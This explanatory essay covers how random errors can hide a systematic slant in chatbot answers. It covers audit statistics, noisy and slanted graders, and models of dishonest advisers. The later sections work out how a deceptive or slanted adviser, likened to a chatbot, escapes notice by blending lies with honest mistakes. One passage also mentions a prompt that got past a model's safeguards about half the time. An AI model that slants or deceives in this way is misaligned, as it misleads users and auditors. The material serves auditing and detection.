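# How random errors can hide a systematic slant in AI answers and other sources

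## What slant and random error are, and how one might hide the other

Slant, or systematic error, is the part of a source's error that leans in one direction on average. Random error, or noise, is the part that is equally likely to go either way. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning has a slant, while one that reads a kilo over on some days and a kilo under on others has random error. Witnesses, referees, newspapers and AI chatbots usually have some of both, and their slant may favour, for example, a home team, a political party or a company.

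A small slant may go unnoticed for a long time in a source that makes many random errors, because the slanted errors are mixed in with errors that lean in no particular direction. This hypothesis depends on how people react to errors as well as on statistics, and it could be wrong. Obvious errors might just as well make people more careful.

The formal definitions come from metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement. Random error "varies in an unpredictable manner", and its average is generally taken to be zero. Repetition therefore helps only against random error. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a US government guide for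 scientists who study what people eat, likewise states that repeat measures cannot reduce systematic error. If people leave biscuits out of their food diaries every day, even a year of diaries will underestimate how many they eat.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture four teams at a shooting range. The first team hits the bull's-eye. The second puts its shots close together but off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. The third scatters its shots around the centre. The fourth scatters its shots around a point that is off centre, and the scatter might hide the slant.

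### How error splits into two parts

Statisticians write the split in one line:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

To derive it, we give each answer an error score *e* and write *e* as *b* + *r*, where *b* is the average error (the slant) and *r* is the remainder, which averages zero. Squaring *e* gives *b*² + 2*br* + *r*². Over many answers the middle term averages zero because *r* does, so the average squared error is *b*² (the bias squared) plus the average of *r*² (the variance).

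The average of *n* answers still has slant *b*, however large *n* becomes. The leftover parts partly cancel, and if the errors are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single answer divided by *n*. With enough answers, almost all the remaining error is slant. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to AI models that answer one question many times, and calls the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

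### One chatbot in two versions

Suppose a chatbot checks factual claims by politicians of two parties, A and B. A wrong verdict favours A if it is too kind to an A politician or too harsh on a B politician, and favours B in the opposite cases. Version one is wrong in 4% of its answers, always in A's favour. Version two is wrong in 20% of its answers, 12% in A's favour and 8% in B's. If an error in A's favour scores +1, an error in B's favour −1 and a correct answer 0, the two versions compare as follows.

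| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Errors favouring A | 4% | 12% |
| Errors favouring B | 0% | 8% |
| All errors | 4% | 20% |
| Net slant | 4 points | 4 points |
| Bias squared | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Variance | 0.0384 | 0.1984 |
| Mean squared error | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Version two is in effect version one with errors in another 16% of answers, split evenly between the parties. (Version one has some variance even though all its errors go the same way, because nobody can predict which answers will be wrong.) Slant makes up less than 1% of the mean squared error in a single answer from version two, but nearly 99% in an average of 10,000 answers.

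Users see far fewer than 10,000 answers. After about 50 answers from version two, a user who recognises every error has seen about ten, and should expect six of them to favour A and four to favour B. A fair coin tossed ten times splits six to four, one way or the other, in 41% of cases, which is more often than it splits evenly. In about one in six batches of ten errors from version two, most of the errors would favour B. Ten errors from version one take longer to collect, about 250 answers, but all ten favour A, and ten tosses of a fair coin all come up heads only about once in 1,024 tries.

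An error rate like version two's is plausible. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate. For Anthropic's Claude, the figure was one in three, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guesses 59% of the time when it does not know a fact.

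### How random error could hide the slant

There are three routes by which version two's extra errors could hide its 4 points, and they call for different remedies.

One way random error can hide a slant is statistical, and it affects even a perfectly attentive auditor with no prejudices. Ten errors that split six to four are too few to distinguish version two from a source whose errors are equally likely to favor either side. Checking more answers solves this problem, though version two requires about five times as many as version one for the same precision.

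Random error can also hide a slant by making each slanted error look like an ordinary mistake. Kahneman and his co-authors observe that a tight cluster of shots invites a causal explanation, such as the bent gunsight, while scatter brings no interesting explanation to mind. A user who finds a rare error in version one may well wonder why it happened, but a user of version two already has an explanation, which is that it makes mistakes.

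Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the company's account of its audit of four chatbots on news questions, describes a similar case. On a question about childcare costs in different countries, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made errors that exaggerated how unusual the United States is. The errors included overstated American costs, understated costs abroad and misread OECD benchmarks. Each error looks like carelessness with numbers on its own, and their shared direction is visible only when they are compared.

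An innocent cause doesn't rule out a slant either. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 same-day news questions in February 2026 and found 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find relevant material, or found a related source with different facts and answered from that. But the substitute sources came disproportionately from the English-language web. On a question about Indians' share of the world's merchant mariners, where the BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Answers can tilt towards English-language accounts of the world without anyone intending it, because slant depends on which way the errors go, whatever caused them.

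Reading more answers does not help a user detect a slant if she excuses each error separately. She could excuse 1,000 errors, 600 favoring A and 400 favoring B, and still not notice that they favor A more often.

Finally, a slant may go unnoticed because people count errors without checking which side each one favours. Published audits can encourage this habit. Forum AI announced that about 30% of 12,542 answers contained a factual error and gave a rate for each chatbot, but it gave a breakdown by political direction only for failures of neutrality, a separate category. The study that McQue described graded errors by harm (5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline). Readers couldn't use either kind of figure to tell version two from a chatbot with ten errors favouring each side. They could if each side's errors were counted separately, but the person counting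 would have to know which two sides to compare. Someone who sorted the chatbots' news errors by party would probably never notice a lean towards English-language sources.

### Two rival predictions

All of this supposes that people react to visible errors by shrugging. They may not.

A rival view is that visible errors make people check more, and that checking reveals the slant. If so, version one would be the more dangerous chatbot, because a user who has gone weeks without catching a mistake has little reason to look for one. About half of the US adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information there that they believed was inaccurate, according to Stanford HAI. But about a third also say they struggle to tell true claims from false ones.

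The weak step in this argument is the one from catching errors to noticing their direction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a paper on scepticism and verification among people who use AI advice, lists earlier experiments that measured how often participants detected errors, whether they corrected the AI's text, and how far they relied on wrong outputs. A person could do well on all of these measures without noticing that the errors lean in one direction.

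The other rival prediction is that people see slant in errors that have none. Kahneman and colleagues complain that in public discussion of human error "Bias is the star of the show" and noise is rarely mentioned. If so, people would mistake random errors for bias. A supporter of B who uses version two would remember the errors that helped A, a supporter of A would remember those that helped B, and both would call the chatbot biased. One of them would be right, but only by luck, because both would also accuse a chatbot whose errors split evenly. Calling a source slanted when it isn't is a false alarm. People can tell the difference only if they accuse slanted sources more often than unslanted ones, and a high rate of accusation doesn't show that they do.

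### A noisy source and a noisy yardstick

To judge an answer wrong, someone has to compare it with a reference, such as a fact-checker's verdict, an official figure or an expert's opinion. That reference can contain errors too.

Slant can only be judged against an outside standard, but random error can be judged without one. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this by showing the targets from the back. With no bull's-eye in view, anyone can see which teams scatter their shots, but nobody can see which teams are off centre. Metrologists likewise define random error relative to the average of endless repeats of the same measurement, and systematic error relative to a true or agreed value from outside.

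Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* measured both the consistency and the accuracy of AI answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff could score consistency from a chatbot's answers alone, because if Monday's answer contradicts Sunday's, at least one is wrong. To score factual accuracy, they needed benchmark answers, which they wrote for 22 questions. Users can check consistency themselves by asking a question twice, but checking for slant is harder because it requires a benchmark that is not itself slanted.

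Benchmarks are rarely free of error. Forum AI used AI judges to grade the chatbots' answers and tuned them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Suppose a judge of that quality decided which party each answer favoured. If the 14% of disagreements were split evenly between the parties, they would only add noise, and the auditor would need more answers to offset it. If 9 points favoured one party and 5 the other, a faultless chatbot would seem to have a slant of 4 points, the same as version two's. Asking the chatbot one question a hundred times doesn't help if the benchmark answer to that question is wrong, because every comparison repeats the same error. The auditor needs more questions, or more judges who err independently.

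Random error in training labels can also enlarge a slant in the model trained on them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained an image classifier to say whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. When the labels were correct except for a 3% slant towards "sad", the classifier also ended up with a 3% slant. When the labels were random apart from the same 3% slant, which few people would have spotted, it called every group sad. The random labels held no information about the faces, so the best guess was always the slightly more common label.

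### What an experiment would have to vary

Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the main hypothesis. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, with advice from three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One algorithm was always correct. One overestimated by about 25 points on average. One gave the correct figure plus random error with a standard deviation of 30 points, so its typical error was as large as the slanted algorithm's. Participants' own estimates averaged 2.66 points too high with the slanted algorithm, compared with 1.15 with the noisy one and 0.62 before any advice. Yet participants' ratings of how much the slanted and noisy algorithms had influenced them did not differ significantly.

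That compares slant with noise. No algorithm in the experiment had both, so the experiment cannot show whether noise makes slant harder to notice. To test that, an experimenter has to change the amount of random error and hold the slant fixed, as between version one and version two. Each version also needs an unslanted counterpart. Version one's would be wrong in 4% of answers, 2% each way, and version two's would be wrong in 20%, 10% each way. If noise hides slant, participants should be worse at telling version two from its counterpart than version one from its counterpart. If errors make people more alert to slant, participants should be better at it. And if people mistake random error for slant, they should accuse both chatbots with the 20% error rate of slant more often.

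Participants would also have to see enough answers for a competent statistician to find the slant. Otherwise, we could learn nothing about people from their failure to find it. The experimenter could then give half of them a sheet with one column for errors that favour A and another for errors that favour B. If the sheet is enough to make them notice the slant, the problem was attention, but if they fill it in correctly, see 60 marks against 40 and still put the imbalance down to honest mistakes, the problem is how they explain errors.

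## How many answers it takes to see a slant through random error

A statistician could find the 4-point slant in either version of the chatbot if she had enough answers. The number she needs depends on the size of the slant, the amount of random error and how sure she wants to be.

### The sample-size formula

Let *b* be the slant in the error scores used above, and σ² the variance of a single score. The average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*. The square root of that variance, σ/√*n*, is the standard error, which is roughly how far the observed average tends to be from the true slant *b*.

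Averages of many scores follow a bell curve, so the average for an unslanted source will lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. A statistician who calls a source slanted whenever its average falls outside that range will wrongly flag 5% of unslanted sources, which is what testing "at the 5% level" means.

She also wants a good chance of catching a source that really is slanted, which statisticians call power. If the true slant is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of her samples will fall short of the line and her power is only 50%. For 80% power the slant has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So she needs *b* = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√*n*, which rearranges to

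*n* ≈ 7.85 × (σ/*b*)²

That is for one source tested against a known standard, here a slant of zero. If she compares two groups of answers instead, both averages contain random error and the variances add, so she needs twice as many in each group:

*n* per group ≈ 15.7 × (σ/*b*)²

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with AI help, reports that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 essays per group, which matches the formula's result (15.7 × 4). The study had only about 20 per group. With a neutral AI assistant, it found a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which was not significant, and it attributes this to low power "rather than absent bias". But a sample that small would usually show no significant difference whether or not the bias was there, so the result can't tell us which explanation is right.

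Because the ratio σ/*b* is squared, halving the slant or doubling σ quadruples the number of answers needed. Doubling the error rate only roughly doubles it, because with these scores σ² is the error rate minus *b*². The table gives the number needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Error rate | Slant of 4 points | Slant of 2 points | Slant of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 190 | 780 | 3,100 |
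| 20% | 970 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 40% | 1,950 | 7,800 | 31,400 |

Slants of this size are realistic. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 52 biases detected in language models, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. Smaller biases may well exist, but they would have been hard to detect with these tests.

For a fixed number of answers, the same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest slant that the test would find with 80% power. It equals about 2.8 × σ/√*n*. With 500 answers and a 20% error rate, it is 5.6 points. An auditor with that many answers would detect version two's slant only about half the time.

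### Counting which way the errors go

In the sign test, the statistician ignores correct answers, which give no evidence of direction, and counts how many errors favour each party. If the source has no slant, each error is equally likely to favour either party. She therefore calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one she sees.

All of version one's errors favour A. Five such errors would not be enough to show a slant at the usual 5% threshold, because a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of attempts. Six are enough, because the chance of six matching flips is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%. At a 4% error rate, 150 answers contain six errors on average, but many batches of 150 contain fewer. In 200 answers, the average is eight errors and the chance of at least six is 81%.

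Version two's errors favour A 60% of the time, which is 0.1 more than a fair coin. The share of *n* errors that favour A has a standard error of 0.5/√*n* if the true share is 50%, and √(0.6 × 0.4)/√*n*, or 0.49/√*n*, if it is 60%. For 80% power,

0.1 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)/√*n*

so √*n* is about 13.92 and *n* is about 194 errors. One answer in five is an error, so she needs about 970 answers. The general formula gives almost the same result: σ²/*b*² is 124 for version two, and 7.85 × 124 is 973. For version one the ratio is 24 and the formula gives 188, slightly fewer than the sign test.

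A user who asks three questions a day would need nearly eleven months to collect 970 answers from version two, but less than ten weeks to collect 200 from version one. She would also have to recognise every error and write down which side it helped. She can expect ten errors in 50 answers, which is far too few because the sign test would require them to split at least nine to one. Version two gives such a split in A's favour less than 5% of the time.

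If she predicts before looking that the slant favours A, she can use a one-sided test, which ignores lopsided splits in B's favour. The 7.85 then falls to 6.18, and version two needs about 770 answers. If she has no idea which groups to compare, she needs more answers. For example, if she tests twenty possible slants and divides the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them, the 7.85 rises to about 14.9 and she needs roughly 1,850 answers.

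These figures rely on the bell curve, which fits large samples better than small ones. An exact calculation for version two gives about 199 errors instead of 194, which hardly matters. The approximation mattered more in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), which used a similar formula to plan audits of whether a model had seen test questions in training. The formula often called for small samples, and those sample sizes failed in all nine settings that had passed the paper's validity checks. Simulating the actual test first gave safer sample sizes.

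### What a noisy yardstick costs

So far, the statistician has known for certain which party each error favours. Suppose instead that her yardstick, the reference against which she judges answers, names the wrong party at random in a fraction *e* of cases. If the true share of errors favouring A is *s*, the share she measures is

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*

Any difference in *s* therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*. With *e* = 0.2, version two's 60% becomes 56%, so its excess over a fair coin falls from 10 points to 6. The required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8, to about 540 errors and 2,700 answers. At *e* = 0.5, the yardstick is no better than a coin toss, so the difference disappears.

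Grading errors increase the number of answers needed even more when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose an auditor compares how often a chatbot errs on claims by each party. The true error rate is near 4%, and her grader confuses right with wrong 20% of the time. The grader will mark about 22% of answers as wrong, and most of those marks will be mistaken. Grading errors shrink the measured difference between the parties and add variance, so she needs between 12 and 13 times as many answers as she would with an error-free grader.

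Real graders also tend to make one kind of mistake more than the other. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses the general form of the factor, which is one minus the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. In the paper's tests, seven fairly small open models judged whether answers matched a reference. On the easier of two question sets, the best model had a factor of 0.91 and the worst 0.09. Ignoring changes in variance, an auditor would need about 1.2 times as many answers with the best model as with a perfect grader, and over 100 times as many with the worst.

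In seven of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the factor was zero or negative. All seven involved hard questions and a prompt that withheld the reference answer. A grader with a negative factor accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, so any difference it measures has the wrong sign.

### Why a slanted yardstick is worse

All of this assumes that the grader treats both parties alike. If it doesn't, the measured average combines the chatbot's slant with the grader's, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that combination more precise.

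If the yardstick itself is slanted, more answers make the auditor surer of the wrong verdict. Suppose a yardstick like the lopsided AI judge described earlier adds 4 points in A's favour when it scores an unslanted chatbot with a 20% error rate. After 970 answers, the auditor has an 80% chance of wrongly finding the chatbot slanted, and after 4,000 she is almost certain to do so. If the yardstick leans 4 points the other way when it scores version two, it cancels that version's slant, and the average converges on zero.

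*False Confidence* (2026) documents a reversal of this kind in medical imaging. The study scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae on 76 images against expert labels, and again against labels produced by another model. Differences between groups were significant against the automated labels (*p* = 0.026) but not against the expert labels (*p* = 0.27). The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels and shared errors, so their outlines resembled each other. This raised the average score from 0.897 to 0.973 and cut the spread within groups to about a quarter of its size. Scoring against the automated labels looked more precise because they contained the same mistakes as the outlines being scored. With only 76 images, the comparison with expert labels could have missed a real difference between groups, but agreement between two models with shared errors is not evidence of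 one.

Adding more AI judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine judges from seven model families as they decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. If all nine leaned towards the same party, the average of their verdicts would lean that way too, even with no random error left.

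The usual remedy is to get better labels for some of the answers. In the standard approach described by *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), researchers draw a random subset with known probabilities and obtain trustworthy labels for it. An estimate from that subset alone is sound but wastes the rest of the data. Zhang and Martinez combined human labels for 10% of items with the models' own ratings. In the seven settings where the grader performed at or below chance, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 27 percentage points to 4. (Random labelling would do somewhat less well, because they picked the labelled items to match the true proportions.) The labels did not improve verdicts on individual answers, but this may not matter much to an auditor, since a slant is a property of the whole set.

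### Asking the same question again

The formulas assume that the answers are independent. If an auditor asks one question ten times, the answers will probably resemble each other, so she will learn less than she would from asking ten different questions.

Statisticians correct for correlation between answers with the design effect. If each question gets *m* answers and any two answers to it have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. Dividing the number of answers by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. As *m* grows, the effective sample size for one question approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a million answers to one question are about as informative as two independent ones.

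On Zhang and Martinez's easier question set, each model rated every item ten times, and the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across both sets, an analyst who treated the ten as independent would typically report a standard error too small by a factor of 2.7. Less information is lost when answers to the same prompt vary more. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, the correlation was 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

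Related questions cause the same problem as repeated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

Suppose an auditor collects her 970 answers from version two by asking 97 questions ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so she has the equivalent of 176 independent answers. The smallest slant she can reliably detect is about 9 points instead of 4. If she ignores the correlation, she will raise false alarms far more often than the 5% of the time she intended.

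The correction assumes that she wants to know about questions in general. NIST, the US standards institute, asks evaluators to state whether their accuracy figure describes the benchmark's own questions or a wider population, because the uncertainty differs. For a verdict on one particular question, repeated answers are exactly what she needs, though perhaps more than she expects. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated a comparison between two versions of one prompt with a large difference in the number of brands recommended. Five runs of each version had only 15–19% power, and 80% required between 15 and 25 runs. (He is affiliated with a company that sells the method and withdrew several results from the paper's first version, but the simulation is new.)

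### "No bias found" or too few answers

An audit may report no slant because the model has none, or because the audit was too small to detect it. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) proved where this ambiguity begins for one common kind of audit.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute, such as the gender of the person in a text, from a language model's internal activity. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Hai and Li's set-up, a fraction α of the texts contains a marker such as "he" or "she". The rest are neutral and dilute the signal. The marked texts form two clusters whose centres lie *s* standard deviations apart.

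When *s* is small, the best possible probe beats 0.5 by about α*s*/(2√π). A worthless probe tested on *n* texts, half from each group, scores 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*). Detection requires the first quantity to exceed a multiple of the second, which gives a threshold for α:

α\* ≈ 2.05 × *z*/(*s*√*n*)

Here *z* combines the false-alarm rate and the power, as 1.96 + 0.84 did above. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is 2.49. When the fraction of marked texts is below α\*, even the best probe lacks the stated power, and a score near 0.5 is no evidence that the model is clean. Because of the square root, detecting half the fraction of marked texts requires four times the sample, as before.

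Hai and Li tested the theory on six open models, most of them old and small, and four attributes. When every sentence had a marker, the probes scored 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had markers, scores on the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The clusters were so far apart that *s* almost didn't matter, and with 300 texts, at least 5–6% had to be marked for even a 50% chance of detection. Probes also have to learn from limited data, and in simulations they needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. The theorem concerns what a model represents internally, and a model that represents gender well can still give unslanted answers.

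Audits that search for unknown patterns have even less power. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure that checks whether a model errs more often on examples with some property, such as long questions. It shuffles the property labels to make decoys, which show how large a difference chance alone can produce. A pattern that stands out from the decoys must then reappear in fresh examples, in the same direction and with a gap of at least 10 points.

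The researchers planted one real pattern in simulated data the size of their three audits, which had between 115 and 160 examples. The error rate was 40% for examples without a certain property and higher for examples with it.

| True gap in error rates | Chance that JANUS confirms it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.4–1.0% |
| 10 points | 1.5–3.7% |
| 15 points | 3.8–9.7% |
| 36–37 points (two larger audits) | about 80% |
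| 46–47 points (smallest audit) | about 80% |

The small samples account for much of this. By the two-group formula, even a single comparison chosen in advance, with 80 examples on each side, could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more. A 10-point gap would need about 385 examples on each side. The rest comes from searching many properties and splitting the data in two. Repantis and colleagues therefore wrote that they could not rule out real differences of 5 to 15 points when JANUS found no patterns on two public benchmarks. More data would not help with gaps below 10 points, because the procedure does not report gaps that small.

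An auditor tells readers more by reporting the range of slants consistent with her data than by reporting only "not significant." *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found a gap of −0.2 percentage points between demographic groups in how often a model recommended a callback, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. That interval rules out a gap close to 4 points. Another of its comparisons was also near zero, at +0.01, but the interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in earlier published work.

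### When more answers are enough, and when randomness helps

Random error delays the discovery of a slant but can't prevent it if the errors are independent and the auditor has many answers and a reliable standard for judging them. It is often easy to get many answers from an AI model. A developer can ask a chatbot 1,000 different questions in an afternoon, while a user may need a year to ask that many. Random error is therefore a serious statistical obstacle for users and small audits, but a minor one for a well-funded auditor with good labels.

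She can also remove some of the noise by using paired prompts, which are identical except for the party named. Miller recommends comparing models' scores question by question for a similar reason. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so the shared difficulty cancels out. If the scores within a pair of prompts have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/*b*)², so a correlation of 0.5 requires half as many pairs as no correlation.

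Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable next word. At that setting, a model that gives "true" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both answer "true" every time, so the auditor can't see that the first was almost evenly split.

Zero temperature can even change the average. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right varies evenly across the questions from one third to 1. At normal temperature it is right two thirds of the time. At zero temperature it is right on every question where that probability exceeds one half, which is three quarters of them. If these were instead probabilities of favouring party A, switching off the randomness would add about 8 points in A's favour.

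Repeated sampling at the normal temperature shows how often a model gives each answer, which the single verdict doesn't show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove (2026)* cites a case from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 2, in which one prompt got past the model's safeguards in about half of the sampled responses, so a single response would have missed the weakness about half the time. A political lean on one question takes more samples to establish. If a model sides with A in 60% of its answers, an auditor needs about 194 samples to tell that from an even split, by the same arithmetic as for version two's errors.

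## Why a dishonest adviser gains from honest mistakes

The errors discussed so far simply happened, but an adviser who means to mislead can choose when to do it. Economists have modelled such advisers since the 1980s, often with financial tips in mind. In these models, the listener cannot see what the adviser wants, so she judges him by his record, and he knows this.

### When one lie exposes the liar

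Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how a person decides whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may gain more by using that credibility to deceive. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the dishonest adviser as choosing between building his reputation by telling the truth and exploiting it by lying.

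The adviser in Sobel's model knows the truth, so an honest one never says anything false. A listener who later discovers a false statement can therefore be certain that the adviser lied. This means a dishonest adviser can deceive the listener only once, and would do best to save the lie for a decision that matters. Morris notes that the threat of exposure can even keep a dishonest adviser truthful, provided he cares enough about later decisions.

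### Noisy information gives the liar an excuse

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) dropped one assumption, that the adviser knows the truth. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes the adviser in the model as a financial journalist. In each round he receives private but imperfect information about an asset. An honest journalist always reports what he has heard. An opportunist may report the opposite and trade on his private information. If the news is good, he reports bad news to lower the price, buys cheaply and waits. The asset's performance then shows whether the report was right, and the public revises its opinion of him before the next round.

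Even an honest journalist sometimes publishes a false report because his information is wrong, so a false report doesn't prove that a journalist lied. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". They also conclude that reputation alone won't keep insiders honest, so markets may need to limit insiders' trading.

### How much suspicion one false statement creates

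Suppose an adviser's information is right with probability *p*. An honest adviser passes it on, so he makes a false statement with probability 1 − *p*. An opportunist reverses the message 20% of the time. He says something false if his information was right and he reversed it, or if it was wrong and he passed it on:

0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)

The listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the adviser is an opportunist, or odds of 1 to 9. After he makes a false statement, she should update those odds by Bayes' rule, multiplying them by an opportunist's chance of making a false statement divided by an honest adviser's chance.

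With *p* = 0.99, the honest adviser is wrong 1% of the time and the opportunist is wrong 0.198 + 0.008 = 20.6% of the time, which is 20.6 times as often. The odds therefore become 20.6/9, or 2.29 to 1, and her suspicion is 2.29/3.29, or about 70%.

With *p* = 0.8, the honest adviser is wrong 20% of the time and the opportunist 0.16 + 0.16 = 32% of the time, so the opportunist is only 1.6 times as likely to be wrong. The odds become 1.6/9, or 0.178 to 1, and her suspicion is 0.178/1.178, or about 15%.

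The opportunist does less damage in the second case, because some of his reversals turn a wrong message into a right one. His lies add 12 percentage points to his error rate, compared with 19.6 when *p* = 0.99. But this explains little of the gap. If he reversed about 33% of messages, his lies would add 19.6 points here too, and one false statement would still raise her suspicion to only 18%.

Several false statements in a row have the following effect.

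| False statements in a row | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 98% | 43% | 22% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 31% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 93% | 54% |

Opportunists rarely make five false statements in a row, and each true statement lowers suspicion. At *p* = 0.8, a true statement multiplies the odds that the adviser is an opportunist by 0.68/0.8, or 0.85. In 25 statements, an opportunist will typically make 8 false ones and 17 true ones, which multiplies the odds by 1.6⁸ × 0.85¹⁷, or about 2.7. After catching him in eight falsehoods, the listener is still only 23% sure that he is an opportunist. At *p* = 0.99, about five of the 25 statements would be false, and she would be over 99.9% sure.

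On average, each statement by the *p* = 0.8 opportunist multiplies the odds against him by 1.6^0.32 × 0.85^0.68, or 1.041. Suspicion rises from 10% to 95% when the odds grow 171-fold, which takes about 129 statements. At *p* = 0.99, it takes about 12 statements.

The fixed 20% is a simplification. In the economists' models, the opportunist chooses how often to lie based on his reputation. Morris worked out an example in which a dishonest adviser lies most of the time when his reputation is very low or very high, because one more statement will hardly change it. He is more truthful when his reputation is in between, because he then has the most to gain from being believed later.

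### When all the lies favour one side

Benabou and Laroque's journalist wants the public to believe the opposite of the truth, so his lies increase his errors without slanting them in one direction. Morris's dishonest adviser always wants the same decision, whatever the facts, which makes him closer to a chatbot that favours party A.

Suppose A and B are right equally often, and an adviser says which is right on each question. His information is correct 80% of the time. An honest adviser passes it on, while a slanted one says "A" in 20% of the cases where his information points to B. The listener again starts at 10%. Morris's formulas then give these results.

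| What he said | What was true | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 16.7% |
| A | A | 10.4% |
| B | A | 8.2% |
| B | B | 8.2% |

If an adviser may be slanted towards A, a false statement in favour of B is exactly as much evidence against a slant as a true one, because a slanted adviser is less likely than an honest one to say "B" in either case. Honest mistakes therefore help a slanted adviser by making his lies look like ordinary mistakes. About half of them also favour B, which counts as evidence of his good faith.

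The table also shows that a listener takes longer to detect the slant if she counts errors without noting whom they help. The slanted adviser is wrong in 26% of cases, 18% in A's favour and 8% in B's. She reaches 95% suspicion after an average of about 139 statements if she records what he said and what was true, but needs about 489 if she records only whether he was right.

Watching which way advice leans also has a drawback, which is Morris's main subject. An honest adviser who says "A" and turns out to be right still loses a little reputation. If he expects his advice to matter more in future than it does today, he may say "B" when he believes "A", so that people will keep listening to him. Morris proves that when future advice matters enough, the listener learns nothing from the first round. By the same logic, a company that fears accusations of favouring A has a reason to make its chatbot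 lean towards B.

### News outlets that agree with their readers

A reader who never learns the truth cannot judge a source by its accuracy. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models readers who cannot observe an outlet's quality directly, so they judge it partly by how well its reports fit what they already believe. This gives outlets a reason to slant their reports towards those beliefs. *Spin Cycle*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where Gentzkow taught, stresses that the slant can arise without partisan reporters, political pressure or readers who want to hear that they are right.

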